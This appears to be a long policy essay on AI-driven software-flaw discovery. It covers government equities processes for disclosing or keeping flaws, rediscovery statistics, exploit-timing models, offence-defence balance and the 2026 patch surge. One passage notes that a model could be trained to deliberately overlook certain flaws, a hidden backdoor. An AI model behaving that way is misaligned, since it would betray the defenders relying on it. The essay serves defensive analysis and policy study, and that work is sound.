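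Britain is trying to reduce its dependence on foreign AI while also deepening it. In the Treasury's October announcement, Narayan says, "We cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas." The same package includes a new biosecurity laboratory that will receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. Those credits could be worth more than three times the £60 million the package adds to a fund for British AI companies.

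If a government runs an open-weight model on its own computers, nobody abroad can switch it off, and private code stays in the country. The government then has to pay for the hardware and for people to run it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills about a terabyte of memory, which takes at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Hundreds of agents working at once would need many more. American companies design most of the suitable chips, so the government would still depend on them to some extent, although chips it had already bought would keep working.

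Security agencies would also have to decide how far to trust a Chinese model. Someone could train a model to overlook certain kinds of flaw, and this would be hard to detect because every model misses some flaws. Agencies could partly guard against this by scanning the same code with models from different countries and comparing the results.

Several countries could share the cost. The European Union already pools some cyber defence under its Cyber Solidarity Act, in force since February 2025. The act links national monitoring centres and creates a reserve of private companies to help with major incidents. CERT-EU's experiment also showed that an EU body can build flaw-finding agents from publicly available models.

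Sharing computers is safer than sharing the flaws they find. Suppose each of 27 member states had an independent 2% chance per year of leaking a common list of unpatched flaws, an invented figure. The chance of at least one leak in a year would be

1 − 0.98²⁷ ≈ 42%

Members could avoid much of this risk by sharing computers but keeping their results separate. They would still have to agree who goes first when a large attack hits several of them at once.

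Training a national model gives a government the most control but costs the most. In August 2025 South Korea's science ministry chose five teams to develop national general-purpose models, with a target of at least 95% of the performance of the leading foreign ones. Britain has a £1.1 billion AI sovereignty plan, according to SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan*, but the largest American developers spend more than that on computing in a few months. The expense also recurs, because a model is out of date within a year. It is cheaper to train an open-weight model further on the government's own code and past flaws.

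### Is a trailing model good enough?

Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, argue that a national AI capability that lags behind the most advanced models guarantees a country a minimum level of defence but doesn't let it match the strongest opponents.

Open-weight models are useful against attackers who have the same tools. Many of the AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC saw in autumn 2026 relied on cheap open models, and a defender with a good open-weight model can look for the same weaknesses. But attackers can download a new model on the day it comes out, and large organisations usually take 30 to 60 days to install a patch, so even against these attackers the defender may be one or two months late.

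Against a state that has the best closed models, the delay is longer:

4 to 7 months (model gap) + 1 to 2 months (patching) = 5 to 9 months

A flaw that only a frontier model can find could stay open for that long after the attacker could first find it. A defender with the same model would need only the one to two months it takes to patch the flaw.

A gap of a few months between models matters more for some tasks than for others. The British trial found little difference between frontier and near-frontier models at scanning code. In AISI's hardest simulated network, by contrast, models went from always failing to always succeeding within one generation. Live defence may be similarly demanding. In Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' company exercise, a frontier model was a useful defender, but a smaller one was no better than having none.

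Woodward and Rogoyski's argument is therefore stronger for searching code than for responding to an intruder. In live defence, a model that lags behind the best is probably most useful as a backup. An agency could run its agents on the strongest foreign model it can get and keep an open-weight model ready on its own machines. It would have to rehearse the switch, perhaps for a week every few months, because models behave differently even with the same tools. This would cost far less than training a national model. If another order like the one in June cut off the foreign model, the agency would have weaker protection for a few weeks instead of none.

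## Should a government repair or keep the flaws its machines find?

Whether a government should disclose a flaw or keep it for spying depends mostly on how likely others are to find it independently, which is called rediscovery. Keeping a flaw that nobody else is likely to find does the public little harm, but if a rival's machines will find it within months, the government is knowingly leaving its own hospitals and companies exposed. The best measurements, from 2017, put rediscovery at roughly 6–13% a year. No comparable public estimate seems to exist for AI search, though several signs suggest that the rate is now higher.

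### How the United States decides

The American procedure is the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, where "equities" means different agencies' interests in a flaw. Its public charter, the U.S. government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), makes disclosure the default unless there is an overriding interest in using the flaw. Ten bodies sit on the review board: the White House budget office, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA, and the departments of Defense, Justice, Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Commerce and Energy. The NSA, part of the Defense Department, provides the secretariat.

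Suppose an NSA model finds the missing check in the image library from the earlier example. The agency submits the flaw with a recommendation, and the other members have five business days to agree or object. If they cannot reach agreement, the board votes. Members consider how widely people use the library, how likely someone else is to find the flaw, how much harm an attacker could do, and whether owners would install a patch. They weigh this against the flaw's value for spying, policing or military operations, and ask whether another method would achieve the same purpose. They also consider how companies and allies would react if they learned that the US government had known about the flaw.

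Homeland Security would presumably argue for repair because hospitals use the library. The NSA might reply that a foreign ministry uses the same code to open its pictures. If the board keeps the flaw, it must review the decision every year.

Very little is public about the results. The first official count, released in early 2025, was 39 flaws disclosed in 2023, ten of which had first come before the board in earlier years. The release did not include the number of flaws the board kept. Outside estimates of the whole American stock vary a lot. In 2016 Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, put it in the dozens, while the Benton Institute's *Malware Attacks Used by US Government Retain Potency for Many Years* mentions experts who believed it was about 200.

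### What escapes the process

An agency can avoid review if it never learns how an exploit works. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside company to unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, then said it had nothing to submit for review because it had not bought the technical details. The charter also exempts flaws that agencies hold under agreements with companies or foreign partners. As governments buy more hacking tools from companies such as Twenty, more flaws could escape review.

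The charter also excludes bad settings and products designed without security. This exclusion matters more now that AI agents can quickly find exposed passwords and careless configurations. There is often no software maker to tell about such a weakness, and the process does not require an agency to warn the system's owner.

The process also has a weak legal basis. Andi Wilson, a policy analyst at the think tank New America, welcomed the charter's openness but objected that it relied entirely on executive action, according to FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017). Congress has since required annual reports on the numbers, but a president could still rewrite the process without asking Congress.

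### A board built for dozens of flaws

*After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) argues that the United States must change how it decides which software flaws to keep for offensive operations, because AI will soon find many more of them. Michael Daniel ran that process as President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator. He and Healey do not oppose keeping flaws as such. They describe the United States as one of the earliest and most prolific users of zero-days, and recall that the NSA itself wanted to disclose some of the most dangerous ones.

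The number of flaws alone would cause trouble for the board. Anthropic's scan of open-source projects had found 1,094 confirmed serious flaws by late May 2026. If an agency ran a similar scan and the board spent 20 minutes on each flaw, the meetings would take about 365 hours, or nine working weeks for senior officials from ten agencies. The officials would have to rush or let a backlog build up, and the government would in effect be keeping any flaw that was waiting for review.

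Some outside government also support some kind of reform. The security company Rapid7 wants updates to the process, more money for the public databases of flaws, and standard disclosures by AI companies about what their models can do. The abstract of *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026), posted on Schneier on Security, argues that disclosure must become a coordinated national and international effort involving software makers, infrastructure operators and emergency services. Neither says that governments should stop keeping flaws.

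The government could shrink the board's workload fairly simply by disclosing flaws automatically unless an agency asks to keep a particular one. The board would then review only those requests. An agency needs a few reliable ways into each target, and a thousand flaws in the same kind of software are far more than it can use. When flaws are plentiful, an agency also loses less by giving up any single one.

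Software makers are already overwhelmed. Renee Dudley and Doris Burke, in a ProPublica story that Techdirt republished in August 2026, report that Mythos Preview found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" bugs in Microsoft's SharePoint software in April alone. A manager told colleagues that engineers were in "a mad dash" to catch up. By September, Anthropic's project had disclosed 2,300 flaws in 392 open-source projects, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). Of these, 421 (18%) were known to be patched, compared with 14% of the serious flaws reported by late May.

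Sending software makers another thousand raw reports would therefore not protect anyone quickly, and might delay more urgent repairs. A government would help more by sending a tested patch with each report, or by passing the findings through a clearinghouse such as Gold Eagle. But slow patching is a poor reason to keep flaws secret, because makers can't fix flaws they don't know about.

### Britain's process

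GCHQ published an outline of its own Equities Process in November 2018. The process also starts from the position that disclosure is best. A panel of technical experts from the intelligence agencies considers each flaw, and disputed cases go to a board whose chair usually comes from the NCSC. The NCSC's chief executive leads an oversight committee, and the hardest cases can go as far as the Foreign Secretary.

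The American and British processes differ mainly in who gets a say. In the United States, the departments that look after banks, trade and energy have permanent seats. In Britain, other departments take part as needed, and GCHQ provides both the people who want to use the flaw and, through the NCSC, the people who want it patched. But the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, oversees how GCHQ applies the rules, an outside check that the American process lacks.

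Britain exempts from its review flaws that an ally has already put through a similar one, and flaws in products whose makers no longer support them. Exempting unsupported products is reasonable if no patch can ever come, but owners could still disconnect an old machine if warned. China requires companies to report flaws in their products to the state within two days, but it has published no comparable review procedure.

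### How often do two searchers find the same flaw?

Ablon and Bogart (2017), of the American research institute RAND, had unusual access to real zero-days. For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, they studied about 200 flaws and their exploits from a company that sold them to governments and other customers. The flaws dated from 2002 to 2016, and 40% were still unknown to the public, according to Federal Times. The researchers checked when the rest had become public. In a typical stockpile, outsiders had found and disclosed under 1% of the flaws after 90 days and about 5.7% after a year.

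*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* concluded that disclosing a flaw may protect people only modestly, and that keeping it can be a reasonable choice. The average life of 6.9 years supports this. If flaws disappeared at a constant rate, about 13.5% would be lost each year. More than half of that loss would come from causes other than rediscovery, such as a maker rewriting the faulty code without noticing the flaw.

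The 5.7% figure counts only flaws that others independently discovered *and disclosed*, as Ablon explained in a talk on the study, so it would miss any that a Chinese or Russian agency found and kept secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes the same objection, since secret rediscovery is what critics of stockpiling fear most, and adds that the collection was small and possibly unusual. A competitor also had a different experience. Logan Brown of Exodus Intelligence, which also sells zero-days, told Motherboard, for *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, that their average life was closer to one year and the maximum three.

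In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) used the bug records of four software projects instead. They looked mostly at flaws of high or critical severity and counted how many at least two independent parties had reported. They treated Google's automated fuzzing system as a party if an outsider had found the same flaw.

| Software | Flaws | Found more than once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
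| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

People still often quote this study's figure of 15–20%, which comes from the July 2017 version. The researchers then found that some of the Chrome "duplicates" were automatic reports from Google's own system or repeat reports by the same person. They removed these, checked the rest by hand and published the lower figures in October.

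Even the corrected figures count only flaws that a second person reported before a patch made further reports pointless, so they are not quite yearly rates. A patch might take a week for an open-source project or several months for a phone. When a government keeps a flaw, it does not prompt a patch, so more people have time to find the flaw. Records also miss some repeat discoveries. Two teams found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL within days of each other in 2014, after it had gone unnoticed for years, but OpenSSL's records credit only one.

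Other features of the data push the estimate up. Flaws that people report to makers are probably easier to find than those an intelligence agency collects. This fits figures from Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties, where 16.9% of the most severe flaws were found more than once, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% in the next two grades. In both Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. If nobody else finds a flaw within that month, it may be some time before anyone does.

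### Is the rate higher now?

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that AI may increase rediscovery, but it does not give a rate. The Google Threat Intelligence Group found in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) that AI is measurably changing how fast people find and exploit flaws, and which kinds they find. If everyone searches faster, different people should find the same flaws more often, though Google's finding concerns pace and not overlap.

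The security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published Mythos examples with smaller, cheaper public models, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026). This shows that smaller models can recognise those flaws, but it is much weaker evidence that they would have found them independently, because Aisle already knew which flaws to look for.

The British government's trial suggested that many models scan code about equally well. If so, two states using different models might still find many of the same flaws. Two human experts might have fewer finds in common, because their habits and blind spots differ.

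An agency could measure this by running the latest open-weight models on software in which it already holds flaws and counting how many of those flaws they find. It would have to run the models on its own machines to avoid leaking anything. The result would be a minimum, since a rival may have better models and more patience, and the agency would need to repeat the test with each new generation of models. But the result would be far better evidence for the review board than figures from 2017.

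### What a higher rate does to the decision

If a fraction r of kept flaws is rediscovered each year, the chance that a given flaw is still secret after three years is (1 − r)³. The last column of the table shows the ratio of possible harm to the benefit of keeping the flaw above which disclosure is the better choice. These ratios hold if whoever rediscovers the flaw is hostile and does the full harm, and if disclosure would prevent that harm.

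| Yearly rediscovery | Still secret after three years | Harm at which keeping stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 84% | 6.2 times the benefit |
| 12.7% (Herr and colleagues) | 67% | 3.0 times |
| 20% | 51% | 2.0 times |
| 50% | 12.5% | 1.1 times |

At RAND's rate, an agency could defend keeping a flaw even if an enemy's use of it would do six times as much harm as the agency's own use would do good. At a rate of 50%, it could hardly defend keeping a flaw in any product that its own country's hospitals and companies also use. It might still keep a flaw in a product that only a foreign army uses, because the harm at home would be close to zero.

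The calculation treats all flaws as equally hard to find, so it underestimates how many stay secret over the long term. Suppose half of an agency's flaws have a 35% yearly chance of rediscovery and the other half 5%. The average in the first year is 20%, but after three years 57% of the flaws are still secret, rather than the 51% that a uniform 20% rate would give, because most of the flaws rediscovered early are the easy ones.

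A flaw that a government keeps can also be stolen. The NSA reportedly used a Windows flaw known as EternalBlue for more than five years. It warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen its tools, and Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April, and in May the WannaCry attack used it to disrupt British hospitals that had not installed the patch. Rediscovery rates don't measure this risk, which grows with the size of the stockpile and the number of people and machines that have access to it.

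### Estimating how many flaws exist

Overlap between searchers can also show how many flaws are left to find. Biologists use the same method to count fish. Suppose one team finds 100 flaws in a program, another finds 80, and 20 of these are the same. The second team found 20% of the first team's flaws. If it found 20% of all the flaws, its 80 imply a total of

100 × 80 ÷ 20 = 400

The two teams have found 160 different flaws, so about 240 remain. Even if all the method's assumptions hold, chance alone means the total could be anywhere from roughly 260 to 510.

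The estimate depends on demanding assumptions: the teams search independently, every flaw is equally easy to find, nobody adds or removes flaws in the meantime, and someone correctly recognises when two reports describe the same flaw. If both teams use similar models, they will find the same easy flaws, so the overlap will be large and the estimate too low. The estimate will be too high if the teams divide the program between them, because they will then find few of the same flaws.

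DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge can be used to test the method, because the organisers knew how many flaws they had planted. The seven AI systems together found 54 flaws and ordinary fuzzers found 34, with 32 found by both. From these figures, the method estimates a total of about 57. The two groups had found 56 different flaws, so about one should have remained. There were actually 63, so seven remained. The method got the total nearly right but badly underestimated the number of hard flaws left, which are the ones an intelligence agency would most like to have.

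How often rivals find the same flaws also affects whether disclosure is worthwhile. If software contains so many flaws that rivals rarely find the same ones, keeping a flaw is fairly safe, but patching it does little good because an attacker can use another. In 2005, Eric Rescorla similarly argued that finding and patching flaws has little value. Andy Ozment replied with Microsoft's records, in which just under 8% of flaws had more than one credited finder. Disclosure becomes more valuable as the number of flaws falls, because each patch then removes a larger share of those attackers can still use.

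### Could machines exhaust the supply?

Matthew Green, a cryptographer, thinks AI could make exploitable flaws scarce. Ofonagoro (2026) explains in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* that software becomes harder to break if technology companies continuously search their own products and patch what they find. This would affect police forces as well as spies, because police buy hacking tools to get into suspects' phones when encryption keeps them out.

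New code adds flaws even as old ones are repaired. Suppose a program starts with 400 flaws, its maker removes a fraction f of the remaining flaws each year, and updates add b new ones. The number settles at b ÷ f, where removals equal additions. With 60 new flaws a year and 30% removed, that is 200. Either doubling the removal rate to 60% or halving the new flaws to 30 a year would lower it to 100, but not to zero. Where possible, it is better to reduce new flaws by checking code before release, because flaws caught then never reach users.

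It is hard to say whether b is rising or falling. AI now writes much of the new software, and faster programming can mean more mistakes, but the same models can review each change before release. The removal rate will also differ widely between products. Chrome updates itself on most computers within days, while an old hospital scanner whose maker has gone out of business will keep its flaws even if machines find them. Green's prediction is therefore most plausible for new phones and browsers, and an agency that could no longer break into those could turn to routers and other neglected equipment.

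### When to use a flaw before losing it

A government that keeps a flaw also has to decide when to use it. Using it may reveal it, but waiting gives the software's maker more time to remove it. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) presents a simple model of this choice based on two probabilities. "Persistence", P, is the chance that an unused flaw still works a year later. "Stealth", S, is the chance that a flaw used now still works a year later.

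The holder knows how much is at stake this year but not in future years, and so sets a threshold T, using the flaw only when the stakes are at least that high. Let p be the chance that they are, G the average gain when they are, and w the value today of a gain of 1 next year. The flaw's value V is then

V = p(G + wSV) + (1 − p)wPV

The first part covers years when the holder uses the flaw and the rest covers years of waiting. Solving for V gives

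V = pG ÷ [1 − wP + pw(P − S)]

In this example, a die roll sets the stakes each year, with w = 0.9 and S = 0.3. If the holder waits for a roll of 4 or more and P is 0.95, then p is 0.5, G is 5, and the flaw is worth 2.5 ÷ 0.4375 ≈ 5.71. The table gives the value for every threshold at three levels of persistence. The middle level, 0.865, follows from RAND's average life of 6.9 years.

| Lowest roll at which the holder uses the flaw | P = 0.95 | P = 0.865 | P = 0.5 |
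|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.79 | 4.79 | **4.79** |
| 2 | 5.27 | 5.17 | 4.76 |
| 3 | 5.61 | **5.35** | 4.48 |
| 4 | **5.71** | 5.25 | 3.91 |
| 5 | 5.39 | 4.69 | 3.01 |
| 6 | 4.12 | 3.27 | 1.72 |

The best policy is to hold a long-lived flaw until the stakes reach 4, but to use a flaw at once, whatever the stakes, if it has only an even chance of lasting the year. Waiting is worthwhile only if the flaw is likely to last until something important happens. Axelrod and Iliev therefore concluded that, in the growing market for zero-days, holders will use their flaws sooner as people put more effort into searching. AI search is a much larger increase in effort than the one they had in mind.

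Axelrod and Iliev's best-known case is Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. It relied on four zero-days, so one patch could have disabled part of it. If each zero-day had an independent 86.5% chance of lasting a year, the chance of all four lasting that long was 56%. Axelrod and Iliev think this risk and the high stakes pushed the attackers to act quickly.

The model's answer is sensitive to its inputs. In the last column, immediate use is only slightly better, at 4.79 against 4.76. If better detection also cut the chance of surviving use from 0.3 to 0.1, the best threshold would go back up to 2. Important events may also matter far more than ordinary ones. If the six outcomes are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the best policy changes from waiting for a roll of 5 to waiting for a 3, so the holder still passes up minor opportunities. A critic writing on a University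 of Kent blog complained that users of the model have to guess probabilities and measure things nobody can measure. That is a fair warning against using it to schedule an attack, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on precise numbers.

The model also covers only one flaw. An agency with good machines may expect to find another next month, which gives it even less reason to save the one it has.

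Shortening a flaw's life does not make an agency much more eager to disclose it. In the example, cutting persistence from 0.95 to 0.5 reduces the flaw's value by only 16%, because the holder can make up for most of the loss by acting sooner. The public's risk rises much more if rivals are rediscovering the same flaws. The agency keeps its access after a secret rediscovery, since the flaw still works for both sides. The review board would therefore have to press agencies to disclose, for instance by letting them keep a flaw for 60 or 90 days and requiring a new case for any extension. At a rediscovery rate of 50% a year, the present annual review would come after other people had found half of the flaws.

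## Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

AI has made it cheaper to find flaws, exploit them and repair them, so it helps both attackers and defenders. Which side gains more depends largely on how quickly computer owners install patches. Organisations that update within days probably benefit overall, because software makers now repair far more flaws than before. Those that take months, or cannot update at all, are in more danger, because attackers can turn a published patch into an exploit within hours.

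### What the balance measures

The offence–defence balance is the relative cost of attacking and defending successfully. Sean Lynn-Jones, a security scholar, expressed it as a ratio. If a state must spend $3 million to defeat an opponent that spent $1 million on defence, the balance is 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that this ratio can change as both sides spend more. For example, a wall along a whole border is much more than twice as useful as a wall along half of it, because attackers can walk round a partial wall.

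The cost ratio also leaves out what each side stands to gain. *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (Slayton, 2017) therefore compares each side's benefit from an operation minus its cost. Suppose a company's designs are worth $100,000 to a thief, stealing them costs $150,000, and protecting them costs $300,000. If AI halves both costs, the ratio stays the same, but the theft goes from a $50,000 loss to a $25,000 profit.

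Costs also depend on an organisation's skills and on what the attacker wants to achieve. Slayton examined the Stuxnet attack on Iran's centrifuges, which set back the nuclear programme by less than three months, and concluded that it probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran. According to Slayton's summary for the Belfer Center, *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, the main costs were skilled labour and intelligence about the plant. AI can now do some of the skilled labour, such as finding zero-days. It helps less with gathering intelligence, because engineers often explain to each other in person how to run a plant and never write the details down.

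*Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* (Healey, 2021) argues that attackers have had the advantage across the internet as a whole for decades. This is compatible with Slayton's finding about Stuxnet, since stealing data is much easier than sabotaging a nuclear plant. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine common arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and finds no single answer to how AI would change the balance.

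### Does an attacker need only one flaw?

People often say that an attacker needs to find only one flaw, while a defender has to close them all. Lohn gives an example in which a superior defending agent blocks a million methods of attack and an inferior attacking agent finds only a thousand. The attacker still has a way in if one of the thousand is missing from the defender's million. If the defender had blocked 99.9% of all possible methods and the attacker's thousand were a random selection, the attacker would have about a 63% chance of having a way in (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

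However, the attacker's methods may not be random. If the better agent finds everything the weaker one finds, the attacker gets nothing. An intruder also usually has to get past several defences, such as a firewall, a password check and software that watches for unusual behaviour. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, gives a formula for this:

chance of at least one breach = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

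Adding defences can offset a very large increase in attacks. With ten defences that each fail 43% of the time, five independent attacks have about a 0.1% chance of producing a breach. With 20 such defences, it would take about 21,000 attacks to reach the same risk, and with 30, about 99 million.

The formula assumes that defences fail independently and that attackers learn nothing from failed attempts. Some services also have very few layers of defence. The Heartbleed flaw of 2014, for example, let strangers read other users' private data directly from a web server.

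Lohn also considers attackers who learn, so a defence they have beaten once stays broken. Such an attacker would get past the same ten defences after about 13 failed attempts, and past 20 after about 27. The extra layers no longer stop the attacker, but they give the defender more chances to notice the intrusion.

In one of Lohn's examples, 100,000 learning attackers face 15 defences. Each defence takes about 20 attempts to break, and the defender has a 5% chance of noticing each attempt. The chance that at least one attacker gets through is under 5%. That chance would fall almost to zero if the defender noticed 10% of attempts, but a breach would be practically certain if the defender noticed only 2.5%. The NCSC found in autumn 2026 that attacking agents were noisy, which gives a considerable advantage to defenders who monitor their networks. Defenders could quickly lose that advantage if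 the agents became quieter.

### What happens when both sides search more?

Garfinkel and Dafoe modelled a race to find flaws. If a program has N flaws, and the attacker finds A of them and the defender D, the attacker can expect to have

A × (1 − D ÷ N)

flaws that the defender has missed. The first column of results below applies this formula to a program with 100 flaws. In the model, a flaw becomes harmless as soon as the defender finds it, which amounts to assuming that everyone installs the patch. The last column instead assumes that each patch reaches only half of all machines, and shows how many flaws the attacker could use against an average machine.

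| Flaws each side finds | Usable if every machine gets the patches | Usable if half do |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 |

When everyone installs the patches, more searching helps the attacker at first, because the two sides rarely find the same flaws. Once each side has found more than half of the flaws, more searching helps the defender, who by then has found most of what the attacker finds. But when only half of machines get each patch, more searching keeps helping the attacker, even after the defender has found every flaw.

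The model leaves out the new flaws that programmers keep adding. It also assumes that the two sides search independently. If they use similar AI models and find the same flaws, the defender does better than the table suggests. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought the short-term effect of automated searching was uncertain, but that defenders would clearly gain if they could find a large majority of flaws faster than new ones appeared.

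### The case for defence

A software maker can search its source code for flaws before anyone else can use the program, as large companies already do. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, describe how Google used AI to find a flaw in the SQLite database program and repaired it before release. They add that most of the code in use is old, and that in 2025 models were much worse at reworking old code than at writing new code.

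A maker can also repair a flaw once and protect every product that adopts the patch, as with the one-line fix for the image library in the earlier example, while an attacker has to break into each victim separately. Defenders can share what they learn about an attack, but attackers who share a method risk alerting the people who could block it.

Defenders also have an advantage on their own networks. Lohn notes that they can easily scan a gigabyte of software on a powerful computer, whereas an intruder who scanned it on the network or copied it elsewhere would risk discovery. Defenders do not have this advantage with open-source software, because attackers can study it on their own computers.

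Developers can add to these advantages by giving defenders their models first. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* describes software makers using powerful models to repair their products while the public had no access. Mozilla made its Firefox repairs under such an arrangement. The head start ends when open-weight models catch up, within months. Even if a maker patches a flaw in that time, attackers can still exploit it on systems whose owners have not installed the patch.

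### The case for attack

Attackers can learn about a flaw from its patch. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* reports that one of its two researchers exploited several serious flaws within hours, using only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the published descriptions of the flaws and the code's change history. That model dates from 2024, and attackers now have much better ones.

A patch can also suggest where to look for similar flaws. In July 2025 Microsoft patched a flaw in SharePoint, its file-sharing software. Days later, Chinese state hackers began exploiting a similar flaw that Microsoft had not patched.

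Some equipment gets its patches late or never. OpenSSL's developers had a simple fix for Heartbleed, but the makers of industrial controllers and network firewalls had to add it to their own products, test them and send out updates. According to Murphy and Stone, this took weeks, and products whose maker had gone out of business never got the fix.

Routers and similar devices are especially attractive to spies because they rarely run security software. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of investigations by Google's incident-response company Mandiant, describes malicious software that stayed on such devices for nearly 400 days. Many organisations delete their activity logs after 90 days, so by the time they discover the intruder, they can no longer find out how it got in.

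### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time during which attackers have a working exploit and an owner has not yet installed the patch. If both sides start when the maker releases the patch, then

exposure window = installation time − time to build an exploit

| Time to build an exploit | Installation time | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 60 days | 30 days |
| 1 day | 60 days | 59 days |
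| 1 day | 20 days | 19 days |

When AI lets attackers exploit a newly patched flaw in one day instead of 30, the window for attack almost doubles. But if the owner also cuts the time to install the patch to 20 days, the window becomes shorter than it was before AI. Attackers can then gain at most one more day by working faster after a patch, while the owner can still cut up to 19 days by installing it sooner.

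Attackers gain more if they find the flaw before the maker does. Google found that attackers in 2024 exploited flaws an average of one day before a patch was released, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. That lead later grew to the estimated seven days mentioned earlier. Verizon found that the median time to fix flaws already under attack was 43 days.

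Google's minus seven days and Verizon's 43 days cannot be combined into a 50-day window, because they are different kinds of average for different sets of flaws. Verizon's figure is a median, while Google's is a mean, which a few zero-days that attackers used months before a patch can pull down a long way. Together, the figures suggest that for flaws that attackers care about, an exploit often exists before the patch does. Owners are then exposed from some time before the patch is released until they install it.

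Organisations are installing patches more slowly partly because they have more to install. IT Brew's *By the numbers* reports that the median organisation had to patch 16 actively exploited flaws in 2025, up from 11 in 2024. Security Point Break (2026), a blog that summarises Verizon's data, reports that organisations fixed 63.7 million instances of flaws in 2025, about 30% more than the year before. But the total number of instances rose by 78%, from 296 million to 527 million, so the share they fixed fell from roughly 17% to 12%.

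### The patch wave

On 1 May 2026 the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a surge of urgent software updates, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. He expected AI to expose problems that makers had left in their products for years and to cause a "forced correction" across all types of software, as quoted in Computer Weekly.

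The number of flaws being fixed and disclosed rose sharply within months. Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in its July release, a record at the time. It then fixed 1,413 in October, more than in any previous full year, and another 1,093 in November, according to Selden (2026), in *The patch tsunami is here, and it’s not someone else’s problem*. Across all software, the number of flaws publicly disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025.

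The number of flaws that attackers exploit has grown more slowly than the number disclosed. Selden cites Google figures in which monthly disclosures doubled from 5,045 in January to 10,477 in July. Attackers newly exploited an average of 18 flaws a month from January to August, up about 70% from 10.5 a month in 2025 but still a tiny fraction of the flaws disclosed. An organisation can therefore avoid much of the risk if it can identify the few dangerous flaws and patch them first, although it may not know which they are until an attack has begun.

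Installing every patch at once is also risky. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, report that Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the US aviation regulator and the NSA all had outages within about a week in November, which suggested that hurried patches were breaking things. Even reliable patches would cause some failures at this volume. If an organisation installs 300 patches in a month and each has a one in 1,000 chance of disrupting something important, the chance of at least one disruption is 26%.

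The NCSC recommends updating by default but makes exceptions for safety-critical systems, according to Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*. A hospital might let office laptops update automatically but test a patch for its drug pumps before installing it, keeping the pumps off the internet in the meantime. The agency also wants makers to rule out whole classes of flaw by design, for example by using programming languages that prevent memory errors. Such a language would have stopped attackers from exploiting the mistake in the image library.

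### Organisations that cannot keep up

Murphy and Stone argue that a single offence–defence balance is of little use to most organisations, because using one means assuming that defenders respond when attackers improve. Google does respond, but what Murphy and Stone call "trailing-edge organizations" have old software, few security staff and other priorities. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% used a second check besides a password.

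Many of these organisations have avoided serious attacks because attacking them was not worth a skilled criminal's time. Suppose an attack on a small company has a one in 20 chance of earning a $20,000 ransom. The attack is worth $1,000 on average, too little to pay for a week of an expert's work. But GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on AISI's hardest test network cost a median of $168. At that price the attack is profitable, even though the company's defences are no worse than before.

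A country's average installation time can fall even while many of its organisations get slower. If half of them cut their time from 30 days to five, while the other half slip from 60 days to 70, the average falls from 45 days to 37.5. A government that watched only the average would think the country was getting safer, when half of its organisations were exposed for longer. It would learn more by tracking the slowest tenth of organisations, or by tracking hospitals and water companies separately.

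Within a single company, too, a fast average patching time can hide an unpatched system that lets attackers in. In March 2017 the credit agency Equifax learned of a serious flaw in software it used and patched most of its systems within days, so its average patching time would have looked excellent. But it missed one old web application. Attackers got in through that application in May and had taken records on about 148 million Americans by the time Equifax shut it down on 30 July.

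Murphy and Stone accept that weak organisations will gain something from AI. These organisations benefit without any effort when their suppliers find flaws and send out updates automatically, and AI can keep the kind of inventory that would have revealed Equifax's forgotten application. But somebody has to fit such a tool to each organisation's unusual mixture of systems. Organisations also tend to spend on security only after an attack, and if many are attacked at once, there will not be enough specialists for all of them. Few hospitals could outbid Bank of America, which, Hendrix and Faler note, brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the flaws that Mythos found.

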